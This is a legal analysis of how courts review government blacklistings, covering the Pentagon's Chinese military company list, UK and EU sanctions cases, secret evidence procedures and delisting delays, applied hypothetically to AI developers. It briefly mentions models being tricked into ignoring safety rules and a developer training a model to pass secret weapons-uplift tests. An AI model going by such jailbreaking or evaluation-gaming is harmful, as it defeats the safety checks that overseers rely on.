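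Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington, DC, blocked the listing in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). He pointed out that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, so a phone maker that ignored them would soon have obsolete products. If a technology's military uses were enough to justify a listing, the Pentagon could list any Chinese technology company, and perhaps American ones with Chinese subsidiaries. Xiaomi submitted evidence that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the heads of companies that made infant formula, chili sauce and barley wine. A local district had nominated Lei, and a committee drawn from several ministries had chosen him.

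The memo also didn't explain how the two facts showed that Xiaomi met the legal test. It stated the facts and the conclusion, and it misquoted the test. The misquoted version would have let the Pentagon list any company affiliated with China's defence industry, but the statute reached such a company only if someone with that affiliation owned or controlled it.

Contreras and the Pentagon also disagreed about what "affiliated with" means. The Pentagon's lawyers cited dictionary definitions to argue that a "common purpose" or "shared characteristics" could be enough. Contreras held that one company must effectively control the other, or the two must be under common ownership or control, which is how the Pentagon's own regulations define an affiliate. Nobody claimed that the Chinese state controlled Xiaomi in this sense. The government's lawyer also conceded that he could not identify any technology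 that Xiaomi had transferred to China's government.

On 5 May 2021 Contreras blocked the listing of Luokung, a Chinese software company, according to the law firm Willkie's *OFAC issues frequently asked question related to Luokung Technology Corp* (2021). The Pentagon had originally listed the company as "Luokong" and had to replace the entry with a correctly spelled one (Willkie, 2021). The dispute was again mainly over the word "affiliated".

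No appeal court reviewed either ruling. The Pentagon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list on 11 May, as the law firm Wiley reported in *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021). Luokung dropped its suit in June after a new executive order let Americans buy its shares again, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2021). Both rulings were preliminary, and the files contained unusually little evidence. Morrison Foerster's *US Court Blocks Trump-Era Designation* (2021) warned that other listed companies might do worse, especially those the Treasury had named separately, because the Treasury's process for adding names is more robust.

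### Congress widens the test

Section 1260H, which Congress passed in 2021, gave the Pentagon a second way to list a company, as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian innovation to strengthen its armed forces. Much of the apparent change in judges' attitudes since Xiaomi comes from this wording, which sets an easier test for the Pentagon's evidence.

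In December 2024 Congress made the test even easier to meet. The first route had required ownership, control or acting as an agent. Congress added "affiliated with", which it defined as "in close formal or informal association". That definition is much closer to the reading Contreras had rejected than to the one he adopted. Congress also lengthened the list of Chinese bodies whose affiliates can be designated, which now includes the police, the Ministry of State Security, the commission that supervises state-owned companies and the ministry linked to Lei's award. A company can also qualify for designation if the Chinese government has named it a "Single Champion", one of its titles for favoured firms.

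Xiaomi might still win on the original record, since an award that also went to a chili sauce maker is weak evidence of a "close" association. But the Pentagon would no longer have to show any control, and a joint research project with the ministry might be enough. The same amendments also help companies by requiring the Pentagon to publish its justification for each listing. The June 2026 list added more than twenty parent companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026).

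### What counts as military-civil fusion?

Judge Paul Friedman, of the same trial court as Contreras, interpreted the second route in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), applying the law from before the 2024 amendments. The statute lists several kinds of "military-civil fusion contributor", and a company needs to fit only one. Friedman found that Hesai fit one because it had built or planned development centres in two industrial zones whose official plans or industry groups promoted cooperation with the military. Hesai objected that Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm would also qualify on that reading. Friedman replied that Congress had made "residing in" such a zone sufficient.

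The words "to the Chinese defense industrial base" were therefore mainly what distinguished military companies from ordinary ones. The Pentagon argued that they added nothing, or at most required a product with both civilian and military uses. Friedman rejected this because nearly every product has some possible military use. He also rejected Hesai's argument that only companies that supply the Chinese military should count, since Congress was worried about civilian innovation that the military might exploit. He settled on a test between the two, under which a company contributes if it makes a product or technology with "substantial military application", even if the Chinese military does not use that company's product.

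This test would protect a company whose product has no military use, such as a maker of chili sauce, but it would protect very few AI developers. A general-purpose language model can help analyse intelligence or write military software, and armed forces buy such models for these purposes. A Chinese AI laboratory with no military customers would probably still meet both parts of Friedman's test if it had an office in one of the relevant industrial parks.

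The Pentagon's evidence that Hesai's sensors had military applications was modest. One source was a business database profile that did not contain the word "military", and another was an article on lasers that did not mention Hesai. The strongest source was an article on the website Defense One about Hesai's growth and the military uses of lidar, the laser-based sensing technology that Hesai makes. The Pentagon also had evidence that Hesai had worked on two research projects with Chinese government agencies that promote military-civil fusion. Friedman found all this "likely sufficient", partly because he thought the Pentagon knew more than he did about military technology.

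The Defense One article was missing from the record when Hesai filed its brief. The Pentagon added it three weeks later and blamed an administrative error, although its lawyer told Friedman that the finding was "primarily concerned with that article". Friedman accepted the article because it supported a reason officials had already given and did not add a new one. This seems too generous, because a company cannot check a finding before it writes its brief if the finding depends mainly on an article that officials neither cited in their decision nor included in the original record.

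It is uncertain how long Friedman's reading will last. *Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties* (Foretek, 2026) reports that D.C. Circuit judges pressed the government at the March 2026 hearing on how broadly it read the law. But Garcia reversed the judgment only because Hesai had received no notice, and he did not decide whether the evidence was adequate or what the statute means.

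Hesai's case also shows that a lawsuit can lead officials to add to their justification for a designation before any judge rules. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that government lawyers had concluded they could not win the suit over Hesai's first listing, according to WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. That listing rested on one ground, and officials had made no separate finding that Hesai contributed to China's defence industry. The replacement decision had four grounds and included the missing finding. Officials evidently did more work because they expected a judge to check it, though they may have been seeking better support for a conclusion they had already reached.

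### What DJI lost, and what it won

The D.C. Circuit's ruling in DJI's case shows how little evidence can support a single finding. The Pentagon had to show that the drone maker was knowingly receiving state assistance through China's military planning apparatus. It relied on a planning agency's recognition of DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and on a news article reporting that such a centre "enjoys" tax benefits and cash subsidies of up to 15 million yuan.

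DJI argued that the article showed only that the company was eligible for these benefits. The D.C. Circuit thought the word "enjoys" naturally suggested that DJI had received them. The court added that a company with a preferential tax rate would be expected to use it, and that the article described many other subsidies DJI had sought and obtained. Another reader could have concluded the opposite, but the substantial evidence standard allows the Pentagon to choose between reasonable inferences.

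DJI then asked why the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which it said held the same title and made products with military uses. The judges said these claims were not in the record. They also held that an agency must explain a difference in treatment only if it has already taken a position on the other company. For example, a regulator that approves two bitcoin products has to explain why it rejects a similar third one. The Pentagon had apparently never considered the three companies, and the court would not require it to search for similar companies before listing one.

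DJI won its challenge to a second finding, that it "contributes" to China's defence industry. Both sides agreed that the law required this finding, so the court assumed that it did. The Pentagon's report had a section on the subject, but officials had blacked out every word below the heading. The trial judge could have read the secret version but instead upheld the finding with arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from other parts of the report.

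This broke the Chenery rule, under which a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to decide which companies qualify, so a judge who supplies the missing reasons is making that decision in the Secretary's place. Garcia asked readers to imagine that the blacked-out reasoning had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers later cited. The court would then have upheld the designation for reasons the Secretary never had.

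The finding that DJI contributed to the defence industry mattered more than its place in the report suggests, because it was what could distinguish DJI from the more than 1,600 entities holding the title that supported the first finding. DJI's victory may still prove small, since the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to examine the secret reasons for the designation, and DJI could lose on those.

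### When officials misread their own sources

A week before the DJI ruling, WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, won outright against a similar listing, at least temporarily. The Defense Department had added it to the Section 1260H list in June 2026 and published a one-sentence justification. The internal report behind the listing gave three grounds, and Judge James Boasberg found in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) that the report misdescribed its sources on all three.

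The first ground was that a Chinese state-owned aviation company held 5.32 per cent of WuXi through an investment fund, but the sources showed that WuXi shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund. Boasberg compared the error to thinking that a household owns 5 per cent of a large company because it invested 5 per cent of its modest savings there. WuXi calculated that the real holding had been worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 per cent of its shares.

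The other two grounds came from a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. The Pentagon said WuXi had been approved to conduct studies with universities and a hospital linked to China's defence establishment. But the table listed WuXi only as a third-party laboratory, and the approvals had gone to others, mostly global drug companies. In one entry, the University of Michigan was the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of the same universities. Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

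Boasberg applied the same "extremely deferential" standard that Friedman had used for Hesai. He accepted that the Pentagon's views on the danger of military-civil fusion, and on the significance of a company's ties to the Chinese state, deserve considerable respect. But he would not defer to an inaccurate account of a document. The article in DJI's case could reasonably be read the way officials read it, but the sources on WuXi could not. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can list WuXi again if it describes the evidence accurately and explains why it meets the test.

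### Bank Mellat and the choice of one target

British judges have looked more closely at why a government chose one target and spared others. In October 2009 the UK Treasury ordered everyone in the British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, saying it had connections with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013). The order effectively closed the bank's British operations. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the Supreme Court quashed it by five to four as irrational and disproportionate (Brick Court Chambers, 2013). A majority of five, not all the same judges, also found that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond.

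During the litigation, the Treasury's case shifted to the risk that Bank Mellat might unknowingly help to finance weapons, according to Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles*. But that risk is inherent in international banking. The majority concluded that the bank posed no different risk from comparable banks, so singling it out was arbitrary, according to the official summary held by The National Archives. The majority also objected that ministers had not given Parliament the justification they later relied on. The minority would have allowed the Treasury a wide margin of judgment, and found a rational connection between the order and its purpose.

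DJI would have had a better chance under this approach, though it would still have needed evidence that the other companies were comparable. The D.C. Circuit's worry about endless comparisons is reasonable when a company complains about rivals for the first time in court, but less convincing when it names two or three of them in a reply to the Pentagon before the decision, as the *Hesai* ruling should now allow. Officials would then have to address a specific point already in the record, but would not have to search for similar companies themselves.

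Suppose a defence ministry bans one developer's model because users can trick it into ignoring its safety rules, and every competing model has the same weakness. A judge who followed *Bank Mellat* would ask why the ministry still buys the others. Even under the stricter American rule, the developer could argue that the ministry took a position on the competing models when it approved them for purchase.

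### Deference on facts, predictions and law

In a panel summary, the American Constitution Society (2019) asked whether the usual reasons for deference, expertise and accountability, still apply when officials did not consult their own experts or the experts disagreed with them. The answer depends partly on where deference comes from. Chesney's theory in *National Security Fact Deference* would justify deference to the executive's factual claims in limited circumstances and help judges reject unwarranted ones. Turner (2009) replied in *The Constitutional Foundation for Fact Deference in National Security Cases* that such deference comes from the Constitution. A company can defeat deference based on expertise by showing that officials used none, but that failure matters less if deference comes from the president's constitutional position.

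The rulings on Xiaomi and WuXi make more sense if officials have to earn the courts' deference. They misread a table of fund holdings, which takes no intelligence training to read.

Nearly 150 former judges told the D.C. Circuit in Anthropic's case that courts should not defer simply because the executive invokes national security (Foretek, *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*, 2026). An essay in Just Security argues that the executive has lost its claim to deference where its statements conflict with its own intelligence. One example is the Trump administration's removal of alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, although US intelligence analysts had concluded that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang. Keisler, Gerson and colleagues add in *The National Security Case for Judicial Review* (Lawfare, 2026) that review often leads to wiser decisions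 and helps the public accept them. The Pentagon's second attempt at compiling a file on Hesai gives this claim some support.

Officials' accountability to voters is a weaker reason for courts to defer in these cases than it seems. The public may blame an official who fails to stop an attack, but few voters will notice when a company is listed by mistake, especially a foreign one. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to list too many companies, and judges are among the few people who can check them.

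How much a court defers to the government depends on the kind of question. Suppose the Pentagon lists a Chinese AI developer because a military university adapted one of the developer's openly available models. A judge can read the university's paper as well as anyone to see whether it names the model. If the Pentagon infers that the developer probably helped the university, the judge will accept that inference if it is reasonable. A judge will rarely disagree with the military's prediction about whether the model would improve Chinese targeting in a war. But that prediction still depends on facts, so if the Pentagon has overstated what the model can do, the developer can challenge that error without disputing the military's view of a future war.

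Whether publishing a model that anyone can download creates a "close formal or informal association" with the university is a question of law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the courts' forty-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges must now interpret such statutes themselves, though they may consider the agency's experience. The ruling had a limited effect on cases about the Pentagon's lists. Contreras had already interpreted "affiliated" for himself in 2021, and Friedman devised his own test for Hesai without relying on *Loper Bright*.

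Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly leave the choice to an official. A judge then checks whether the official stayed within the limits of that power and gave a sensible reason for using it. The version of Section 1260H that applied to Hesai ended its list of military-civil fusion contributors with a catch-all for any other entities the Secretary determined to be appropriate. The Pentagon did not use that clause against Hesai. If it used such a clause against an AI developer, the developer would have little statutory wording to dispute, and its case would depend almost entirely on the evidence and reasons in the file.

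## Can a designation rest on secret evidence?

American courts let the government designate a company partly on evidence that the company never sees. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2011) that every federal court to consider the question had allowed this. British and EU courts also let governments protect their sources, but are stricter about requiring them to tell the target what it is accused of.

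Suppose an intelligence service intercepts an email suggesting that an AI developer gave a foreign army's research institute early access to a model. If officials show the developer the email, the army may learn which account the service is reading. If they withhold it, the developer cannot point out that the access went to a civilian university with a similar name. A judge who reads the email without hearing from the developer won't know about the university either. Courts have tried five ways to handle this problem.

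### The judge reads the file alone

Several US listing laws let officials submit classified evidence ex parte and in camera, meaning to the judge alone. In October 2001, Congress added such a clause to the emergency powers law behind most financial sanctions, as the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio noted in *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2010). Congress added one to Section 1260H in December 2024. This procedure protects sources well and is inexpensive, but the target learns nothing about the classified evidence.

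A judge who reviews secret evidence without hearing the other side's response can still catch some errors. In *American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee v. Reno* (1995), the government used secret evidence against long-time residents who had applied for legal status, saying that they threatened national security. The trial judge read the file and found nothing in it about what the residents themselves had done. It showed only that they were nominal members of a foreign organisation that had engaged in terrorism. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the residents and held that only "the most extraordinary circumstances" could justify such a one-sided process.

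The judge could see that gap just by reading the file, but a plausible false statement is much harder to spot because the person who could correct it is absent.

In *Al Haramain*, the Ninth Circuit doubted whether the 1995 ruling was still good law, but held that fighting terrorism during a declared national emergency was extraordinary enough to justify secret evidence either way. Financial sanctions can easily meet that test because they always depend on a declared emergency. Section 1260H does not require one, so a listed AI company could argue that its position is closer to that of the residents in the 1995 case. The argument would probably fail in Washington, where companies have challenged the Pentagon's list, because the D.C. Circuit has accepted secret evidence since its rulings on the Iranian opposition groups.

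In DJI's case, the Pentagon's reasons for one of its findings are secret. On appeal, the Pentagon asked the D.C. Circuit to read the classified file itself. The court declined and left the trial court to decide "whether and to what extent" DJI or its lawyers may have some form of access. Under Section 1260H, officials "may" submit classified evidence to the judge alone, but the appeals court evidently did not think this bars anyone else from seeing it.

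### An unclassified summary or a cleared lawyer

Al Haramain was an Islamic charity in Ashland, Oregon, that shared a name and some leaders with a large Saudi foundation. In February 2004 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions office, froze the charity's assets while investigating whether it supported terrorism. OFAC gave no reasons, and the only item it specifically requested was a copy of a Koran the charity had distributed.

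The charity therefore had to guess what it was accused of. It guessed correctly that officials were interested in a donation of more than $150,000 for Chechnya, which it said had paid for humanitarian relief. It also wrongly guessed that they objected to its distributing Korans. OFAC designated the charity that September. The charity asked for reconsideration in early 2005, heard nothing, and sued in August 2007. It received the full list of reasons in February 2008, four years after the freeze.

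An earlier explanation might have let the charity address two of the three reasons. OFAC said that Aqeel Al-Aqil, a founder, owned or controlled the charity, but he had resigned almost a year before the freeze and the courts found no evidence that he was involved afterwards. OFAC also relied on the presence on the charity's board of Soliman Al-Buthe, whom it had also designated. Al-Buthe said he had assumed that he was listed because of the charity, and that he would have resigned had he known the charity was listed because of him. The judges noted that he stayed on the board even after 2008, which weakens his claim. Still, a sentence of explanation in 2004 would have let the charity decide whether to keep him on the board.

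In its amended opinion in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), the court held that OFAC had violated due process in two ways. OFAC gave the charity late and incomplete reasons for the designation, and it did nothing to reduce the unfairness of using secret evidence. It could have written an unclassified summary or let the charity's lawyer get a security clearance and read the file.

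OFAC argued that taking these steps for everyone on its lists would overwhelm the office, but it did not claim that either step would have endangered national security. The court replied that very few targets respond to OFAC at all, and that many are foreigners with no constitutional right to ask. OFAC had also written a three-page summary in another charity's case.

The Ninth Circuit accepted that unclassified summaries and access for lawyers with security clearances will not always work. Sometimes the subject of the evidence is secret, so a summary is impossible, and the government may have good reason to withhold a document even from a cleared lawyer. Agencies must therefore decide case by case whether to use either measure.

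The charity still lost its due process claim because the court found the errors harmless. The judges required the charity to show that, with proper notice, it could and plausibly would have changed the result. They had read the secret file and were confident that it could not have. The charity had known about the concern over the Chechen donation and had failed to dispel it. It also could do little about its history as a branch of the Saudi organisation. The charity did win its separate claim that OFAC had needed a warrant to seize its assets.

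This approach to harmless error removes much of the protection the ruling gave. The target must show that its answer to evidence it has never seen would have mattered, and the judges who decide this have heard only the government's account of that evidence. The duty to consider a summary or a cleared lawyer still applies in the western states, including California, where many American AI developers are based. The government decided in June 2012 not to seek Supreme Court review, according to the Charity & Security Network.

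KindHearts, an Ohio charity whose assets OFAC had frozen in February 2006, did better before Judge James Carr. He required the government to prove beyond reasonable doubt that its failure to give proper notice was harmless. Otherwise, he reasoned, the charity would have to rebut facts it still did not know. In May 2010 Carr proposed the following steps, subject to comments from both sides:

1. The judge meets the government alone to work out which classified evidence the charity needs to know about, and whether officials can declassify or summarise it.
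2. If they can, they do so quickly.
3. If that is impossible or not enough, the charity's lawyers obtain clearances and read the documents under a protective order, without telling their client what they contain.
4. The lawyers respond, in a closed hearing if necessary.

Carr also ordered the government to disclose every legal ground for the freeze. If it could withhold some, it could answer any rebuttal by citing a ground the charity had never heard of. The parties later postponed their argument over the remedy so they could hold settlement talks, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Paulson*. The case is therefore better evidence of what one judge thought fair than of how well these steps work.

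Carr was right to put the summary first, because it goes to the people who know the facts. A cleared lawyer who reads that the developer sent a model to a certain institute on a certain day cannot ask the sales team whether that is true. But the lawyer can see the whole document, and may notice information favourable to the developer that is missing from the summary.

### A special advocate and a minimum of disclosure

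Britain uses closed material procedures, in which the government relies in court on evidence that the other side cannot see. To compensate, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the secret material and argues for the excluded party. Under *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998), which govern English civil courts, the advocate may talk freely with that party until the government hands over the secret material, and afterwards only with the court's permission. In cases against the Treasury, a rule headed *Special advocate* (2008) lets the party keep writing to the advocate through a lawyer, but the advocate may only acknowledge receipt unless the court permits more.

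A company in this position has to brief its advocate before either of them knows what the secret evidence is, so it must guess what might matter, much as Al Haramain did.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered how far a special advocate can make up for a suspect not seeing the secret evidence. The case concerned three men under control orders, which restricted the movements of people suspected of involvement in terrorism. The special advocates in the case agreed with an earlier judge that they can test whether evidence is reliable and consistent, and can suggest innocent explanations. They also agreed that, without instructions from the suspect, they cannot supply facts that contradict the secret case or explanations they haven't thought of.

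Nine judges allowed the men's appeals, following a ruling the European Court of Human Rights had issued shortly before the hearing. Suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions, but they need not learn the sources or all the details. For example, if the government alleges that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. But if he hears only general assertions, and the decision depends "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret material, the hearing is unfair however convincing that material is.

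Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, thought that experienced judges would seldom reach an unjust result without this rule. He supported it because reasonable suspicion is such a low threshold that officials can meet it by misreading innocent facts, and a judge cannot reliably tell when they have. He also thought the public needs to see that a decision is just. His point about low thresholds applies equally to the American substantial evidence standard.

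Lord Hoffmann thought the European court's ruling was wrong and agreed to allow the appeals only because Britain was bound by it. He accepted that people sometimes answer apparently unanswerable charges, but said lawyers know this is rare. He argued that a rigid disclosure rule would stop the government from controlling dangerous people whenever it could not safely reveal the main evidence. He may be right that terrorism suspects can rarely refute such evidence. The Xiaomi and WuXi files give reason to doubt that the same is true of companies, because they contained official mistakes that the companies could easily expose. However, those files were mostly public, and nobody outside government can say whether the secret ones are more accurate.

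It is unclear how far the rule protects companies. Lord Phillips applied it "at least" where the consequences are as severe as those of a control order. The Court of Appeal extended it to Bank Mellat's challenge to the Treasury in 2010. A year later, in *Home Office v Tariq*, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance. A ban on one developer's products throughout the financial sector would resemble Bank Mellat's case, but exclusion from a single ministry's contracts might not be serious enough for the rule to apply.

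The EU's Court of Justice set a similar minimum in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived in Britain for about 15 years when the government refused to let him back in after a trip abroad. A tribunal rejected his appeal and gave its reasons only in a secret judgment. The Court of Justice held that officials who want to withhold the grounds for a decision must convince a judge that disclosure would really harm security. Even if they succeed, they must tell the person the essence of the grounds, though the evidence can stay secret. The case was about free movement, but the court relied on the right to an effective remedy, which companies also have.

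The Pentagon's published justifications would often fall short of these standards. In its June 2026 entry for DJI, the Pentagon states that the company is "directly affiliated" with China's industry ministry and the People's Armed Police, but gives no contract, product or date. DJI can do little more than deny this unless the Pentagon also sends it a fuller report, as it did for the previous listing.

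Special advocates remain uneasy about the system. In 2021, 33 of them made a joint submission to an official review of closed procedures, which the UK Human Rights Blog published in *Secret Justice* (2021). Between them, they had worked on every case under the 2013 law that extended these procedures across the civil courts. The blog reported that, as of that December, the government had still not published its own submission to the review. In *The Government response to the independent report*, UK ministers defended the system as a proper balance between open justice and national security.

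### The government proves its reasons or loses them

In October 2001 a UN committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The Court of Justice annulled the freeze in *Kadi and Al Barakaat v Council and Commission* (2008), known as *Kadi I*, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or let him answer it. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi the UN committee's short summary of its reasons, received his comments, and listed him again in November 2008.

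The second case, *Commission v Kadi* (2013) or *Kadi II*, was about whether those reasons were true. The court held that EU officials must show a solid factual basis for at least one reason sufficient to justify the designation, and the target does not have to disprove it. Officials cannot withhold evidence from the judges because it is secret, though the judges may agree to keep it from the target. If officials still withhold evidence, the court decides using only what they have disclosed.

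The judges then went through the summary one reason at a time. One reason was that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. The court found this too vague to answer because the summary did not include the names of the firms or extremists, or any dates. Another was that a Bosnian bank in which he held shares might have been where people planned an attack on an American facility. This was specific enough, but the EU had no evidence for it. The court rejected all the reasons, and Kadi won. The UN had already removed him from its list in 2012, after a review by its Ombudsperson.

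Al Haramain had asked that the government either reveal its secrets or give up the designation. Under *Kadi II*, the government can instead keep a source from the target as long as it shows the judges. It loses the point only if it will not or cannot show them.

The weakness of this method is that a true accusation can fail because the body defending it in court does not have the evidence. The EU had relied on a summary from the UN committee, which was not a party to the case. The ruling meant that the accusations against Kadi were unproven, not necessarily false. A European government that bans an AI model because of a tip from American intelligence could have the same difficulty if the Americans refuse to let its judges see the source. The government would then need its own evidence, perhaps from testing the model.

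### The court leaves the secret evidence out

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner gave up control. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see. The Court said in a one-sentence footnote that it had decided the case on the public record alone.

The Court found that record sufficient. It covered the personal data the app collects from its 170 million American users and the Chinese laws that can force companies to hand data over. The Court deferred to Congress's prediction that China might use this power, without requiring proof that it already had.

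Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote that he was pleased the Court had not considered the classified evidence. He said secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns" because a party normally has a chance to show that the evidence against it is untrue. He thought there might be a way to give parties a similar chance in classified cases, and suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts the federal courts' rules look into it.

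Congress has already passed a deportation law, which Carr pointed to, that provides for an unclassified summary of the evidence or, if an adequate summary is impossible, a "special attorney" who can read the evidence but may not disclose it to the client. This role is close to that of the British special advocate, and lawmakers could copy the provision into the listing laws.

The footnote set no general rule against secret evidence, and a court can decide without considering it only when the public reasons can support the decision. The trial judge in DJI's case also did not consider it, although the Pentagon had given no public reasons for one finding, and the D.C. Circuit reversed that part of the ruling. If an agency's only explanation is classified, a court must either read it or refuse to uphold the finding.

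### How the five methods compare

| Method | What the target learned | Protection of sources | Chance of catching an error | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | DJI: only the heading above the secret reasons | Very high | Low for false facts; better for gaps and irrelevant evidence | Lowest |
| Summary or cleared lawyer | KindHearts: a three-page summary of the classified evidence | High if officials draft the summary carefully | Good if the summary is specific | Drafting time; a clearance can take months |
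| Special advocate with minimum disclosure | AF: entitled to enough detail to instruct his advocate | High, though the minimum may itself point to a source | Good | Extra lawyers and closed hearings |
| Proof or loss of the point | Kadi: a short summary of reasons | High if the judges can read the evidence in secret | High, but some true accusations fail | Heavy work for the court; Kadi's second case took over four years |
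| Public record only | TikTok: all the evidence that the Supreme Court used | Complete for evidence left out | High for the evidence used | Low if the public evidence is strong |

The long delays are weak evidence against disclosure. Al Haramain waited four years for its reasons because OFAC did not send them, and a short summary would have taken far less time. It does take officials real effort to decide, sentence by sentence, what could identify a source, but they would have to do this for relatively few targets, since most never ask.

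Giving the company a summary of the secret evidence and letting a lawyer with security clearance read the full file works better than doing either alone, because the company can answer the summary while the lawyer checks it against the file. Special advocates are most useful when the government has good reason not to trust the company's own lawyer with the evidence.

### Which secrets are likely in an AI case?

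The record against Anthropic was entirely public, so its case gives no guidance on secret evidence. But officials who designate an AI developer might want to protect several kinds of secrets, which call for different treatment.

**Intercepted messages** are the hardest kind of secret evidence to handle. Officials can often disclose the allegation without the source, for example that the developer gave a named institute access to a model in a given month. A cleared lawyer or special advocate can then examine the message itself. But if only a few people knew about the arrangement, the allegation alone would reveal that one of them had talked or that someone was listening. Britain's minimum disclosure rule would then force the government to either risk exposing the source or drop the designation. An American judge could read the message without the developer or its lawyers seeing it, which is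 easier to defend for a short emergency order than for a ban lasting years.

**Test methods** are a different problem because a developer that obtains an agency's secret questions for measuring whether a model helps people build weapons can train the model to pass. The developer still needs to know which version of the model officials tested, with what settings, and roughly how it failed. It might discover that they tested a copy someone else had modified. A lawyer is unlikely to find faults in the test itself, so a technical expert with a security clearance should examine the questions and, if possible, run them again.

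Officials should normally disclose a software vulnerability privately to the developer, who can fix it, and keep it out of the published decision. If they suspect the developer planted the flaw, they have a reason to withhold it, since the developer could destroy the evidence. But they can copy the evidence first and then ask the developer to explain it.

**A rival's trade secrets** may enter the file if a competing developer reports, for example, that the target copied its model or has hidden ties to a foreign government. Such information can be commercially sensitive without being classified. In business disputes, courts routinely let outside lawyers and experts read this kind of material under a protective order, without a security clearance. The target should at least learn that the accusation comes from a competitor, because that competitor may win the target's contracts if officials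 believe the accusation.

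## What can an appeal achieve, and how long does it take?

A company that wins its case often stays on the list, because American courts tend to send a flawed designation back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency reconsiders. The agency can then reach the same result with better reasons. Companies that got off a list within a year mostly won an early court order or reached an agreement with the officials who had listed them.

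### The People's Mojahedin in three legal systems

Britain, the EU and the United States all designated the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement, as a terrorist organisation. The group won court challenges in all three, but its delisting took between seven months and eleven years from its first victory in each.

| System | First designated | First court victory | Delisted | Time from victory to delisting |
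|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | March 2001 | November 2007 | June 2008 | 7 months |
| EU | May 2002 | December 2006 | January 2009 | 25 months |
| United States | October 1997 | June 2001 | September 2012 | 11 years, 3 months |

In Britain, 35 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the Home Secretary to lift the ban, and he refused in 2006. They appealed to the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission, a tribunal that can read secret evidence and order the government to lift a ban. In November 2007 it found that the group had given up violence years earlier, and it called the refusal "perverse". The Court of Appeal read the secret evidence, found nothing reliable in it that contradicted the commission's finding, and refused the government permission to appeal in May 2008. The next month, Parliament approved lifting the ban.

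The EU reviews its terrorist list at least every six months, and each review produces a new legal decision. In December 2006 the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the group's listing because nobody had told the group what the evidence against it was. By then the Council, which represents the member governments, had adopted a newer list, and it kept the group on that one. In October 2008 the court annulled a later decision because the Council had not properly explained why the British tribunal's finding made no difference. The Council had already replaced that decision with one based on a French criminal investigation. The court annulled the replacement in December 2008, one day after the hearing. The Council had again decided before showing the group the new evidence, and France would not let the judges see part of it. The Council dropped the group at its next review.

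The first successful American challenge won the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran a hearing but did not end its designation. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the State Department owed the group notice. The department then sent the group its unclassified evidence, considered the reply and confirmed the designation. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2003). It found the unclassified evidence sufficient by itself, partly because the group had in effect admitted to attacks in Iran.

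By 2010 the group had a better case, because it could point to nine years without violence. The D.C. Circuit ruled for it again that year but again left the designation in place. Lawfare's *Court Gives State Department Deadline to Resolve FTO Status of Iranian Group* reports that about 600 days after the ruling, more than three times the statute's 180-day limit, the Secretary of State still had not decided whether to lift the designation. The group had no decision to appeal, so it asked for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels an official to perform a duty. On 1 June 2012, in *In re People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2012), the D.C. Circuit gave the Secretary four months to decide and warned that it would otherwise cancel the designation itself. She delisted the group on 28 September, three days before the deadline, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

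The State Department may have waited because an undecided petition gave it leverage over the group, which it would have lost by ruling either way. Secretary Hillary Clinton had told Congress that year that the group's cooperation in closing its camp in Iraq would be a key factor in her decision.

The three systems used different legal tests and looked at different periods, so the courts' powers explain only part of the gap. But the British tribunal and, in 2010, the D.C. Circuit heard much the same claim, that the group had disarmed. The tribunal could decide whether this was true and order the ban lifted, while the D.C. Circuit could only tell the Secretary to reconsider.

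### Why Hesai won and stayed listed

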